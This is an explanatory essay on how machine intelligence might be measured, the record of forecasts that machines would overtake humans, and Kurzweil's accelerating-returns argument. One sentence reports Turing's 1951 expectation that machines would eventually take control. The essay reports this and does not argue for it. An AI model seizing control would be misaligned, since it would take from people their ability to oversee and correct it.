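# Exponential growth in machine intelligence, and whether humans remain the most intelligent beings on Earth

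## What does it mean to be the most intelligent being on Earth?

Machine intelligence is the ability of computer systems to do work that takes thought when people do it, such as proving a theorem, writing software or learning an unfamiliar game. Since the 1950s, some researchers have predicted that this ability will grow at an accelerating rate and overtake our own. The prediction contains two claims. The first is that machine intelligence grows exponentially (by a constant percentage per unit of time) or even faster. The second is that machines will pass human beings, or already have, so that people stop being the most intelligent beings on Earth.

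Machine intelligence could double every year for decades and still not reach human level if the doubling stopped too early. It could also overtake humans by improving by the same small amount each year, provided human ability stayed roughly where it is. Even if computing power grows exponentially, machine ability may not. If each doubling of computing power adds only a fixed amount to what machines can do, their ability grows linearly. Determining which of these is happening requires first specifying what intelligence measures.

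### Three ways to measure intelligence

Psychologists measure intelligence by ranking people. Alfred Binet's 1905 test gave children 30 short tasks and compared each child with others of the same age. The original intelligence quotient divided a child's "mental age" by the real one and multiplied by 100, so a ten-year-old who performed like a typical twelve-year-old scored 120. Modern tests instead fit people's results to a bell curve with an average of 100 and, in the United States, a standard deviation of 15. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, point out that an IQ therefore always describes a person relative to some larger group. A score of 130 means that someone scored above about 98% of people, not that they are 30% more intelligent than average. Because the scale has no natural zero, "the machine's IQ doubled" has no definite meaning, and IQ can support claims about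 a machine's rank but not about exponential growth in its intelligence.

Human intelligence tests are also harder to interpret when machines take them, because a program's score can reflect its programmer's intelligence. François Chollet notes in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that developers can look at the tasks in a human test, work out the solution themselves and write it into a program, as Thomas Evans did in the 1960s for geometric analogies.

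Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two AI theorists, wanted a scale that makes no reference to people. They start from the idea that intelligence is a general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions. An environment is anything that responds with new observations and a reward, a number for how well the agent is doing. In their toy example a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one; if the coins are badly biased, a good player notices and changes the guess. The universal intelligence of an agent π is then

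$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in environment $\mu$, which is at most 1. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$ halves with every extra bit, so simpler environments count for more. The sum runs over $E$, the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.

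The weight falls steeply as an environment's description gets longer. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about one in a million. Going from no reward to full reward in the 20-bit environment adds about as much to the score as gaining an extra thousandth of the possible reward in the 10-bit one. This is one reason Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, scores poorly. Chess is a single, fairly complex environment, and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of its observations, its actions and the rewards that followed, then picks the best-looking action 90% of the time and a random one otherwise.

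The main practical problem is that no procedure can compute $K$ in general. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, concede that this makes it hard to build a usable test. The weights are also open to dispute. They rest on Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to decisions across many environments but rejects the razor as a reason for choosing these weights. Other weights could reverse the ranking of two agents.

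Even taken at face value, the formula makes both claims hard to support. The weights add up to no more than 1, so the score has a ceiling, which only an uncomputable ideal agent called AIXI reaches. Intelligence on this scale therefore cannot keep growing exponentially. Nobody knows how humans would score. Legg and Hutter suggest that people might not do especially well against some learning algorithms, since much of the brain specializes in processing signals from the human senses.

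Chollet rejects the single absolute scale, arguing that the only range of tasks anyone can meaningfully test is the range that matters to humans. He also thinks that skill is the wrong thing to measure, because developers can produce it with hand-coded knowledge or enough training data. OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. But it handled only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found reliable ways to beat it. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks, given its built-in knowledge, its experience and how far the tasks differ from what it has already met. If two learners have the same starting knowledge and the same practice, the one that ends up more skilled is the more intelligent.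 *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that the tests built on this idea use one class of abstract puzzle, and may measure a knack for those puzzles.

The definitions can rank an ordinary adult and GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, in opposite orders. By July 2026 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-open problem in mathematics, so it would rank far above the adult on a test of mathematical attainment. The adult would rank higher on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes it as a set of small puzzle games without instructions, in which players have to work out the rules and even the goal, and are scored on how few actions they need. People can solve all of the games, but Sol did so badly that OpenAI was puzzled, according to its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).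 The two settings let the model keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories, so part of the gap came from how the test was run. Nobody can say whether Sol or the adult would score higher on Legg and Hutter's measure.

Humans' lead on ARC-AGI-3 did not last. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that this newer model, with similar memory features switched on, used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. The model had become the more efficient learner in terms of experience but not money, so any claim that one system learns "more efficiently" than another has to name the resource. The run cost $17,332, while the human testers received about $12.78 per game attempted before bonuses, and the energy their brains used, priced as electricity, cost less than a tenth of a cent per game.

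### Which humans, and what kind of machine

"More intelligent than humans" could mean more intelligent than ordinary people, a champion, or a team. ARC Prize took its human baseline from about 500 members of the public, whom it had not selected for puzzle skill. A champion would have set a higher baseline, and a team might have set an even higher one.

The claim that humans are the most intelligent beings on Earth also leaves open the range of tasks. Narrow ability covers one task or a family of similar ones. Chess is an example, and machines have played it at a superhuman level for decades. General ability carries over to tasks that nobody prepared the system for. Chollet treats generality as a matter of degree and thinks humans are less general than they tend to believe. People are good at finding the shortest route through a small set of points, but when experimenters asked for the longest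 route, people did worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb. They pack shapes well in two dimensions, less well in three and hardly at all in four. So the claim is best read as covering the broad range of things that people do and care about, a choice that already favors humans.

The answer also depends on whether a machine is compared with one person or with many working together. Intelligence tests score individuals, but vaccines and spacecraft come from large groups with libraries, instruments and a division of labour. A machine could outperform every living mathematician individually and still produce less mathematics than the whole profession.

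Superintelligence usually means a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual activity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes three forms, which the reading guide *Superintelligence 5* summarizes. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. At a thousand times human speed, a year of thinking takes less than nine hours. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and is strongest on work that splits into parallel parts. It improves by adding members or organizing them better. A quality superintelligence, whatever its speed, can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot.

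A person with pencil, paper and unlimited time could carry out the steps of any computer program, so the difference between better and faster intelligence is partly the difference between tasks that would take a person years and tasks that would take longer than a lifetime. Collective intelligence, in which many minds work together, seems the easiest form to reach from an ordinary starting point, because software is easy to copy. Ten thousand copies of a program equal to one good engineer might outperform any human engineering team if they could coordinate, although no single copy would be more intelligent than the engineer.

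### What the human lead over other animals rests on

*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) tested two explanations for why humans are more intelligent than other great apes. The obvious one is that human brains, which are roughly three times as large, are better at everything, including memory, learning, inference and planning. The other is that humans have a special talent early in life for learning from and communicating with others, which lets children absorb other skills from their culture.

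They gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees in African sanctuaries, 32 orangutans in Indonesia and 105 German children aged two and a half, who could talk but were years away from school. Ten tasks concerned the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward or judging quantities. Six were social, such as following someone's gaze or copying a demonstrated solution. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have outscored the apes by a similar margin on both kinds of task.

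| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Solving a problem after watching a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Judging quantities after an addition | 64% | 69% | 61% |

The children and the chimpanzees tied on the physical tasks, but the children scored about twice as high on the social ones. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that adults owe most of their distinctive abilities to this early talent for social learning, and that a child who grew up outside any human culture would develop few of them.

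The social gap is hard to explain away, but the tie on physical tasks is weaker evidence than it looks. On some tasks, guessing would succeed 50% or 33% of the time, which compresses differences in scores. The children beat both ape species on the three causal tasks that did not require handling a tool, and the paper accepts that humans may specialise in understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's intentions. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average and the children were toddlers, so the tests would miss a general advantage that appears later in childhood. Oddly, *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports largely comparable results from 18 macaques and baboons. Either monkeys and apes are closer in ability than most people assume, or the tasks are too coarse to separate them.

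Still, if the cultural explanation is even half right, "the most intelligent being on Earth" describes a person together with their cultural inheritance. Much of that inheritance is written down, and a machine that learns from text draws on it too.

### Doubling times and logarithmic scales

Under exponential growth, the doubling time stays the same. A quantity that starts at $N_0$ and doubles every $T$ years reaches $N_0 \cdot 2^{t/T}$ after $t$ years. For modest growth rates, dividing 70 by the yearly percentage growth gives the doubling time in years, so a quantity growing 7% a year doubles every ten years. Ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024, and twenty by about a million.

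Exponential growth can make overtaking look sudden. Suppose that some machine ability stands at 1/1,024 of the human level and doubles every year. After seven years it is only at an eighth of the human level, and an observer could reasonably call it unimpressive. Three years later it matches the human level, and three years after that it is at eight times that level. Going from half the human level to double takes just two years.

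On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal multiples (1, 10, 100 and so on), so exponential growth appears as a straight line. If the line bends upward, the doubling time is shrinking, and how fast it shrinks determines whether the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. If the first doubling takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, all the doublings fit into four years. The equation reaches infinity at that date, though no real quantity does. Mathematicians call such a date a singularity, and growth that reaches one in this way is hyperbolic. If the doublings instead take 2 years, then 2/2, 2/3, 2/4 and so on, their total time grows without limit, so growth is always faster than exponential but stays finite at every date. A few years of data may not be enough to tell such curves apart.

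All of this assumes a quantity with a true zero. IQ doesn't have one, and neither do most scores that researchers compute from AI benchmarks, but two quantities behind AI progress do. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If last year's methods needed 10²⁴ operations to reach some level and this year's need a quarter of that, efficiency has doubled twice. The two quantities multiply, so a developer with three times the compute and four times the efficiency can train a model that would have taken twelve times the compute under the old methods.

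Both are inputs, though, and increasing them does not improve every ability. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, more training compute raised scores on most benchmarks between 2019 and 2024, but models that answered without first reasoning at length continued to do poorly on the original 2019 ARC puzzles as late as March 2026. Scores on those puzzles rose with OpenAI's o1 and o3, which work through a problem before answering. That reasoning also takes computing power, but training compute doesn't include it because it happens after training.

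## Who predicted that machines would overtake us, and how have the predictions fared?

The first people to predict that machines would overtake us reasoned from what computers could do in principle, from a handful of early programs, or from the falling price of hardware. They had no benchmark scores or records of training compute to extrapolate from. Several gave dates, and most of the early dates have passed.

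### The famous predictions

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer, argued in a 1951 talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, that machines would soon outstrip us once they could think at all. He reasoned that they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He expected them to take control eventually, but he didn't say when.

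The date people associate with Turing comes from his 1950 paper, where he gave it for a much smaller feat than overtaking us. In what we now call the Turing test, a questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing thought that by about 2000 a computer would play so well that an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it after five minutes. No program managed this by 2000. In 2025 the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that questioners picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of five-minute tests, so Turing's prediction came true about 25 years late.

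The word "singularity" came into the discussion through an obituary, *John von Neumann*, by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with his late friend about how technology kept advancing faster and seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which people could no longer go on living as they had. Ulam mentioned neither intelligent machines nor a date there, so the remark can't be scored as a prediction, though later writers often cite it as an early forecast of runaway machine intelligence. He also described von Neumann's record as a forecaster, writing that most of his guesses about the Second World War were amazingly accurate, but that after it he thought another calamity extremely likely and almost immediate. That calamity never came.

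In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, considered it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He defined this as a machine that could far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he expected the first such machine to design better ones and set off an "intelligence explosion".

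Some of Good's technical guesses hold up well. He expected electronic components to switch perhaps a million times faster than the brain's, but thought the machine would still have to do many things in parallel, as the chips that run today's models do. However, that reasoning gives no basis for choosing the year 2000. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) lists Good's 1962 forecast among those that rest only on the predictor's feelings.

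Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, predicted in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. He and his colleague Allen Newell had written programs that proved theorems in logic and solved puzzles, using rules of thumb to guide a search through possible steps. Simon believed human thinking worked in much the same way, so he expected machines to catch up soon. In 1958 the pair had also predicted that a computer would win the world chess title within ten years. Deep Blue beat Kasparov, the world champion, in 1997, nearly thirty years later than they had predicted.

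The roboticist Hans Moravec tried to calculate when machines would match the human brain. In *Mind Children* (1988), he compared the human retina with computer programs that do similar image processing, scaled the result up to the whole brain, and concluded that a humanlike machine would need about 10 trillion operations per second. He projected that if prices kept falling at the same rate, a $10 million supercomputer would supply that before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. The hardware arrived early, and in 2017 a graphics card costing about $700 could perform 10 trillion arithmetic operations per second. But no humanlike machine appeared in 2010, even though supercomputers had the required power. Armstrong and Sotala argue that forecasters who reason this way have to show that human-level AI requires only more computing and no new insights, which they often don't try to do.

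Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularized the idea of a technological singularity in a 1993 essay. He wrote that within thirty years we would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence, and that he would be surprised if such intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030. He too relied on the growth of hardware, but he allowed for several routes, including computer networks, closer links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. The thirty years ended in 2023, but his later limit of 2030 has not yet passed.

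In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (1999) predicted that before the end of the twenty-first century, humans would no longer be the most intelligent beings on Earth. He qualified this by saying that the answer depends on how we define "human", because he expected people to merge with their machines. He argued that technological progress speeds itself up, and illustrated this with the story of an inventor who asks an emperor for one grain of rice on the first square of a chessboard, two on the second, four on the third, and so on. The first thirty-two squares take about 4 billion grains, roughly the yield of one large field, and the quantities become unmanageable after that. By Kurzweil's count, computers had doubled in speed and capacity about thirty-two times since the 1940s, which put them halfway across the board.

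According to the book's blurb, computers would exceed the brain's memory and computing ability by 2020, with human-level capabilities "not far behind". Whether that happened by 2020 depends on which estimate of the brain's computing capacity one uses, and the estimates differ by factors of thousands. Kurzweil has also predicted that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted that the singularity would occur in 2045.

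The table counts an overdue prediction as late if the event has since happened, and as failed if it has not.

| Prediction | Date given | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Turing (1950): a computer passes for human in 30% of five-minute tests | About 2000 | Late; it had happened by 2025 |
| Turing (1951): machines outstrip us and take control | None | Open |
| Newell and Simon (1958): a computer wins the world chess title | 1968 | Late; a computer beat the champion in 1997 |
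| Good (1965): an ultraintelligent machine, more probably than not | 2000 | Failed |
| Simon (1965): machines can do any work a man can do | 1985 | Failed |
| Moravec (1988): affordable hardware for a humanlike machine | 2010 and 2030 | Hardware early, humanlike machine did not follow in 2010 |
| Vinge (1993): the means to create superhuman intelligence | 2023, or 2030 at the outside | First date failed, second open |
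| Kurzweil: a computer passes the Turing test | 2029 | Open for long, demanding versions of the test |
| Kurzweil (2005): the singularity | 2045 | Open |
| Kurzweil (1999): humans no longer the most intelligent beings | 2100 | Open |

The predictions that came true late concern a single feat that anyone could check. The ones that failed all concern general ability, which they expected too soon.

### A larger sample

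Famous predictions are a poor sample, because people remember the boldest and the most embarrassing. Armstrong and Sotala used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had assembled from the literature. Of these, 95 gave a timeline for AI. Armstrong reduced each timeline to a single year for "human-level AI", taking the midpoint where the predictor gave a range. If someone predicted only a weaker or stronger form of AI, Armstrong used that date unadjusted.

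The predicted dates varied widely. Experts often differed by fifty years, and seven predictions lay beyond 2100. Still, 34 of the 95 predictions placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years after they were made. This fits the old joke that AI is always twenty years away, which is soon enough to make the predictor's work seem important but too far off to embarrass them in their current job. There was little support for another theory, that predictors expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of the 55 predictions that allowed the comparison fell within five years of the predictor's life expectancy.

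Armstrong and Sotala had reasons to expect poor forecasts before they looked at the data. People get good at judgments when they make many similar ones and soon learn whether they were right. Someone who predicts human-level AI makes an unusual judgment and may wait decades to find out whether it was right. They also distinguish progress by "grind", the steady accumulation of work and money, from progress that needs a new idea. Project managers can estimate fairly well how long grind will take, but mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve a major problem.

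The study's best-known finding, that experts predict no better than non-experts, comes from misreading a spreadsheet column. According to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, the public dataset never sorted people into experts and non-experts. The column Armstrong and Sotala used for that comparison recorded how each person had arrived at the prediction, and "expert authority" was one of eight possible entries. Their reading placed Good, Moravec and Kurzweil in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction.

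Armstrong then compared groups by occupation and found differences. Among researchers working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level ability in all areas, 54% of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead. The share was 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. People presumably work on AGI partly because they think it is near, so their optimism could reflect either knowledge or self-selection. There are too few predictions in each group to tell which.

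The study's evidence from failed predictions is also weaker than it looks. Fifteen of the 95 predictions had failed by 2012, and the time between forecast and predicted date was similar for these and the rest. Armstrong and Sotala took this as a sign that newer forecasts might suffer from the same errors. But a prediction could fail by 2012 only if its date had passed, so the failed group excludes most long-range forecasts. A forecast of "16 to 25 years" made in 2012 gives a date between 2028 and 2037, so it could still come true.

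### Recent forecasters mostly expected too little

Since 2022, researchers have collected forecasts that they can score, with precise questions, probabilities and deadlines a few years away. These forecasts have mostly erred in the opposite direction from earlier ones.

The 169 participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included experts in fields such as AI and nuclear weapons, and "superforecasters", who have excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 questions to come due. Four were about AI benchmarks or competitions. On average, superforecasters had given the outcomes that occurred a 9.7% probability, and experts had given them 24.6%. The largest miss concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians.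 AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

A single burst of progress in language models would move the answers to all four questions in the same direction, so they are not independent tests. But general pessimism about technology cannot explain the misses, because the same people were too optimistic about other technologies. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50. They also expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least thirty times as much as the machines actually did.

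The institute's later surveys, which put new questions to a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month, show the same tendency. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader commented under the post that GPT-5.2 had solved 5 of 15 problems and that earlier models had between them already solved 3, so the advance may have been less than the five years of progress the forecasts imply.

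A forecast from spring 2026 began to look too low even sooner. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete 80% of the time. When a survey of experts opened on April 20, the best model stood at 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) records that on May 8, with the survey still open, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new model.

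Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous questions that each carried a $1 million reward. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem of that kind was about 2054. A year later, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that experts gave a median 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. Even Benjamin Todd, who had argued in early 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, had put the chance of such a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, names the former Google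 chief executive Eric Schmidt, whose forecast the AI critic Gary Marcus had called "pure fantasy", as one of the few who expected it.

Not every group of forecasters was too cautious. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines the forecasts of 421 people who answered a survey around the start of 2025. Most found the survey through AI newsletters or social media accounts, and half of the respondents expected machines to beat human workers at every task by 2030.

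| What they forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended machine-learning problems (human expert baseline = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing real software bugs | 88% | 80.9% |
| Professional cybersecurity challenges | 62% | 82% |
| Simple tasks on a computer desktop | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
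| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

These enthusiasts were about right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. They predicted about half the actual revenue and overestimated how much the public would worry.

Widely publicized predictions by prominent individuals have often come too early. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of these and marked four as misses, including Elon Musk's forecast of an AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five predictions chosen for their publicity are weak evidence about forecasters in general. Todd, who compared a wider set, judges that AI company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that whatever they expected in six months tended to arrive in six to eighteen. The forecasts in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario with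 an unusually fast path to superintelligence, were also somewhat early. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on their quantitative measures was about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they raised that estimate to about 75% in July 2026.

### What a mixed record supports

The failed predictions of Good and Simon are weak evidence that machines will never overtake us, since predictions of a computer chess champion also failed for decades until one came true. The failures do count against choosing dates by taking an early success or a hardware estimate and assuming that general ability will follow on schedule. Like Moravec, anyone who uses this method today needs to justify that assumption.

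Forecasters have recently underestimated gains on things AI companies were already improving, usually over periods of one to four years. That doesn't mean they are equally wrong about when machines will surpass humans in general, because benchmark scores could rise quickly while other abilities lag. We also can't use short-term accuracy to decide whose long-term forecasts to believe. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between people's accuracy on the settled questions and their views on risks to humanity by 2100. Epoch AI similarly found that people who expected machines to beat human workers at everything by 2030 forecast 2025 about as well as those who expected it later.

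Simple extrapolation has a better record than individual judgment. In the tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a formula that continued each existing trend, although part of the formula's success came from questions about things that change slowly. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014), which presents five case studies of well-known claims about AI, including Kurzweil's, also judged models superior to expert judgment and found experts generally overconfident.

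Extrapolation still requires choosing the right trend. Todd thinks many of his early forecasts were too low because AI progress sped up after 2024 and he assumed it would partly slow again. He also misjudged the shape of benchmark curves, on which a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a later rise from 10% to 20%. Extrapolation also needs a quantity that people have measured for years, which exists for chess ratings and programming tests but not for intelligence as a whole.

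Given this record, any predicted date should have wide error bars on both sides, and forecasts that continue a measured trend deserve more trust than those that jump from a trend to general intelligence. Some larger predictions can be tested soon. Kurzweil's date for the Turing test is 2029, Vinge's predicted range ends in 2030, and the tournament's next questions come due that year. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. In 2022 the superforecasters gave that a 1% chance, and the experts 9%.

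## Does exponential growth in computing mean exponential growth in intelligence?

Computing power is one of the few quantities behind AI with a century of measurements, so forecasters have often extended its curve to predict when machine intelligence will arrive. Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) gives the best-known argument for doing this, which also underlies his dated forecasts. A new technology follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then hardly at all once engineers have got what they can out of the method. By then a rival method is usually ready to begin another S-curve from a higher starting point. Kurzweil holds that progress across the whole series is exponential because engineers use each generation of tools to build the next.

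He put the feedback into equations in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. Let $V$ be the speed of computing per dollar and $W$ the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Then

$$V = c_1 W, \qquad \frac{dW}{dt} = c_2 V$$

In Kurzweil's model, computer speed is proportional to knowledge ($V = c_1 W$), and knowledge grows at a rate proportional to speed ($dW/dt = c_2 V$). Combining the two equations gives $W = W_0 e^{c_1 c_2 t}$, so knowledge and speed both grow exponentially. Kurzweil then adds spending on computers, which has also grown exponentially. More money makes knowledge accumulate faster, so each doubling takes less time than the last. The curve becomes extremely steep but stays finite at every date, so his singularity is not a mathematical one.

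Much depends on the first equation, in which every discovery about computers adds the same amount of speed. Kurzweil thinks this is conservative, because good ideas multiply one another's effects. A skeptic can answer that each doubling of chip density has required more researchers than the last, which neither equation accounts for.

### Kurzweil's two charts

The first chart shows computing speed per $1,000 for 49 machines built over the twentieth century. The machines used five successive technologies: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, describes only integrated circuits. On a logarithmic scale the points curve upward because the doubling time shortened, from three years between 1910 and 1950 to two years between 1950 and 1966 and about one year by 2001. *When will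 computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) reports a similar upward bend in data on 150 computers.

Computing performance per dollar has kept growing exponentially, but the growth has not kept accelerating as Kurzweil forecast. His fitted curve implies a doubling time of about eleven months by 2025, but Epoch AI finds that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023. The curve also implies that $1,000 would buy about 10¹⁷ operations per second by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's average for the AI chips sold then works out at about 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per second, a thousand times less. Adjusting for inflation and counting 8-bit operations instead would narrow the gap only about fourfold. Kurzweil had expected three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to take over from Moore's law by 2019, but the main AI chips are still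 silicon integrated circuits, redesigned to do huge numbers of low-precision multiplications at once.

The second chart, in *The Singularity Is Near*, covers billions of years. Kurzweil plotted how long ago each milestone in the history of life and technology happened against the time until the next one. With both axes logarithmic, the points fall close to a straight line. To show that he hadn't picked events to suit himself, he combined fifteen lists from other sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan.

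Theodore Modis, a physicist whose grouping of those events into 28 clusters Kurzweil also used, became one of the law's main critics. He objected that what counts as a milestone is a matter of judgment. Using fifteen lists doesn't remove this problem if all the compilers know the recent past better than the remote past. The axes are also a problem because they measure time back from the present. If the gap after each event is half the time between that event and the present, the points form a perfect straight line and the gaps shrink to nothing today. A historian in 1900 who remembered events in the same way would have drawn the same line, with the gaps vanishing in 1900.

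Modis also argued that growth which looks exponential is usually the early part of an S-curve. He thought the milestones could belong to one giant S-curve that was already near its steepest point, after which change would slow. Kurzweil replies that when one S-curve ends another takes over, as had happened at least four times in computing, and that computing will not approach the limits of matter and energy this century. That record is decent evidence about computing but poor evidence for a law that he applies to all technology. Jet airliners reached about 900 kilometers per hour around 1960, and passengers still travel at roughly that speed because nothing faster has replaced them on a large scale.

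Kurzweil's computing chart is easier to defend against the charge of selective evidence than his milestones are. When the computer scientist Jaron Lanier suggested that Kurzweil was choosing points to fit his curves, Kurzweil answered that the trends became clearer as he added more machines. He asked whether Lanier thought that some calculating device from about 1901 offered better value than those of 2001. That is a good answer for computing, which can be measured in calculations per second per dollar, but milestones have no such units.

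### The complexity brake

In 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves accepted that hardware would keep improving but denied that software would keep up. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they argued that the software for human-level AI would have to come from understanding the brain in scientific detail, duplicating brains, or building an equivalent from scratch, and they expected none of these by 2045. Understanding the brain would require science to accelerate massively, and they saw signs of the reverse. In a passage reproduced in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they wrote that the brain's structure gets harder to understand as researchers learn more about it, because a closer look keeps revealing more variation. They called this the complexity brake.

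In *Kurzweil Responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that his critics had ignored the arguments in his 2005 book. He had argued there that the genome contains about 800 million bytes of information, or 30 to 100 million after compression, which is around a hundred million times too little to describe every connection in an adult brain. The genome must therefore specify a much simpler design, which growth and learning then fill in, and researchers need to understand only that design. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that every detail matters, though even a simple design can be very hard to work out from the adult brain.

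Developers have since built language models by training artificial neural networks on enormous amounts of text, without a detailed understanding of the brain. Allen and Greaves may well have been right about neuroscience, but the brake they described applied to copying the brain's design, an approach developers mostly didn't take. Kurzweil had also backed that approach, calling it the "most compelling scenario" for obtaining the software.

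### An input, not a measure

Even Kurzweil describes hardware as "necessary but not sufficient" for human-level ability. And even if software keeps up, machines' ability may grow only linearly.

In Moravec's account of thirty years of robot vision, each new skill took ten times the computing power of the one before. With 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second), a program could track a white line. With 10 it could follow a complex gray patch, and with 100 a moderately unpredictable road. With 1,000 it could roughly sense its surroundings in three dimensions, and with 10,000 it could find objects in clutter. If computing power doubles every year, a robot gains one such skill about every 3.3 years, and the pace never increases.

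Following a road may be a far bigger achievement than tracking a line, in which case the steps in ability are growing. Nobody can settle that without a scale for the skills, and operations per second don't measure them. Moravec's examples do support the weaker claim that more computing brings new abilities.

### How much computing does a brain do?

If the human brain performs a certain number of operations per second, estimating that number might at least show when machines have enough hardware to match it. Moravec, Kurzweil and the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated it in different ways.

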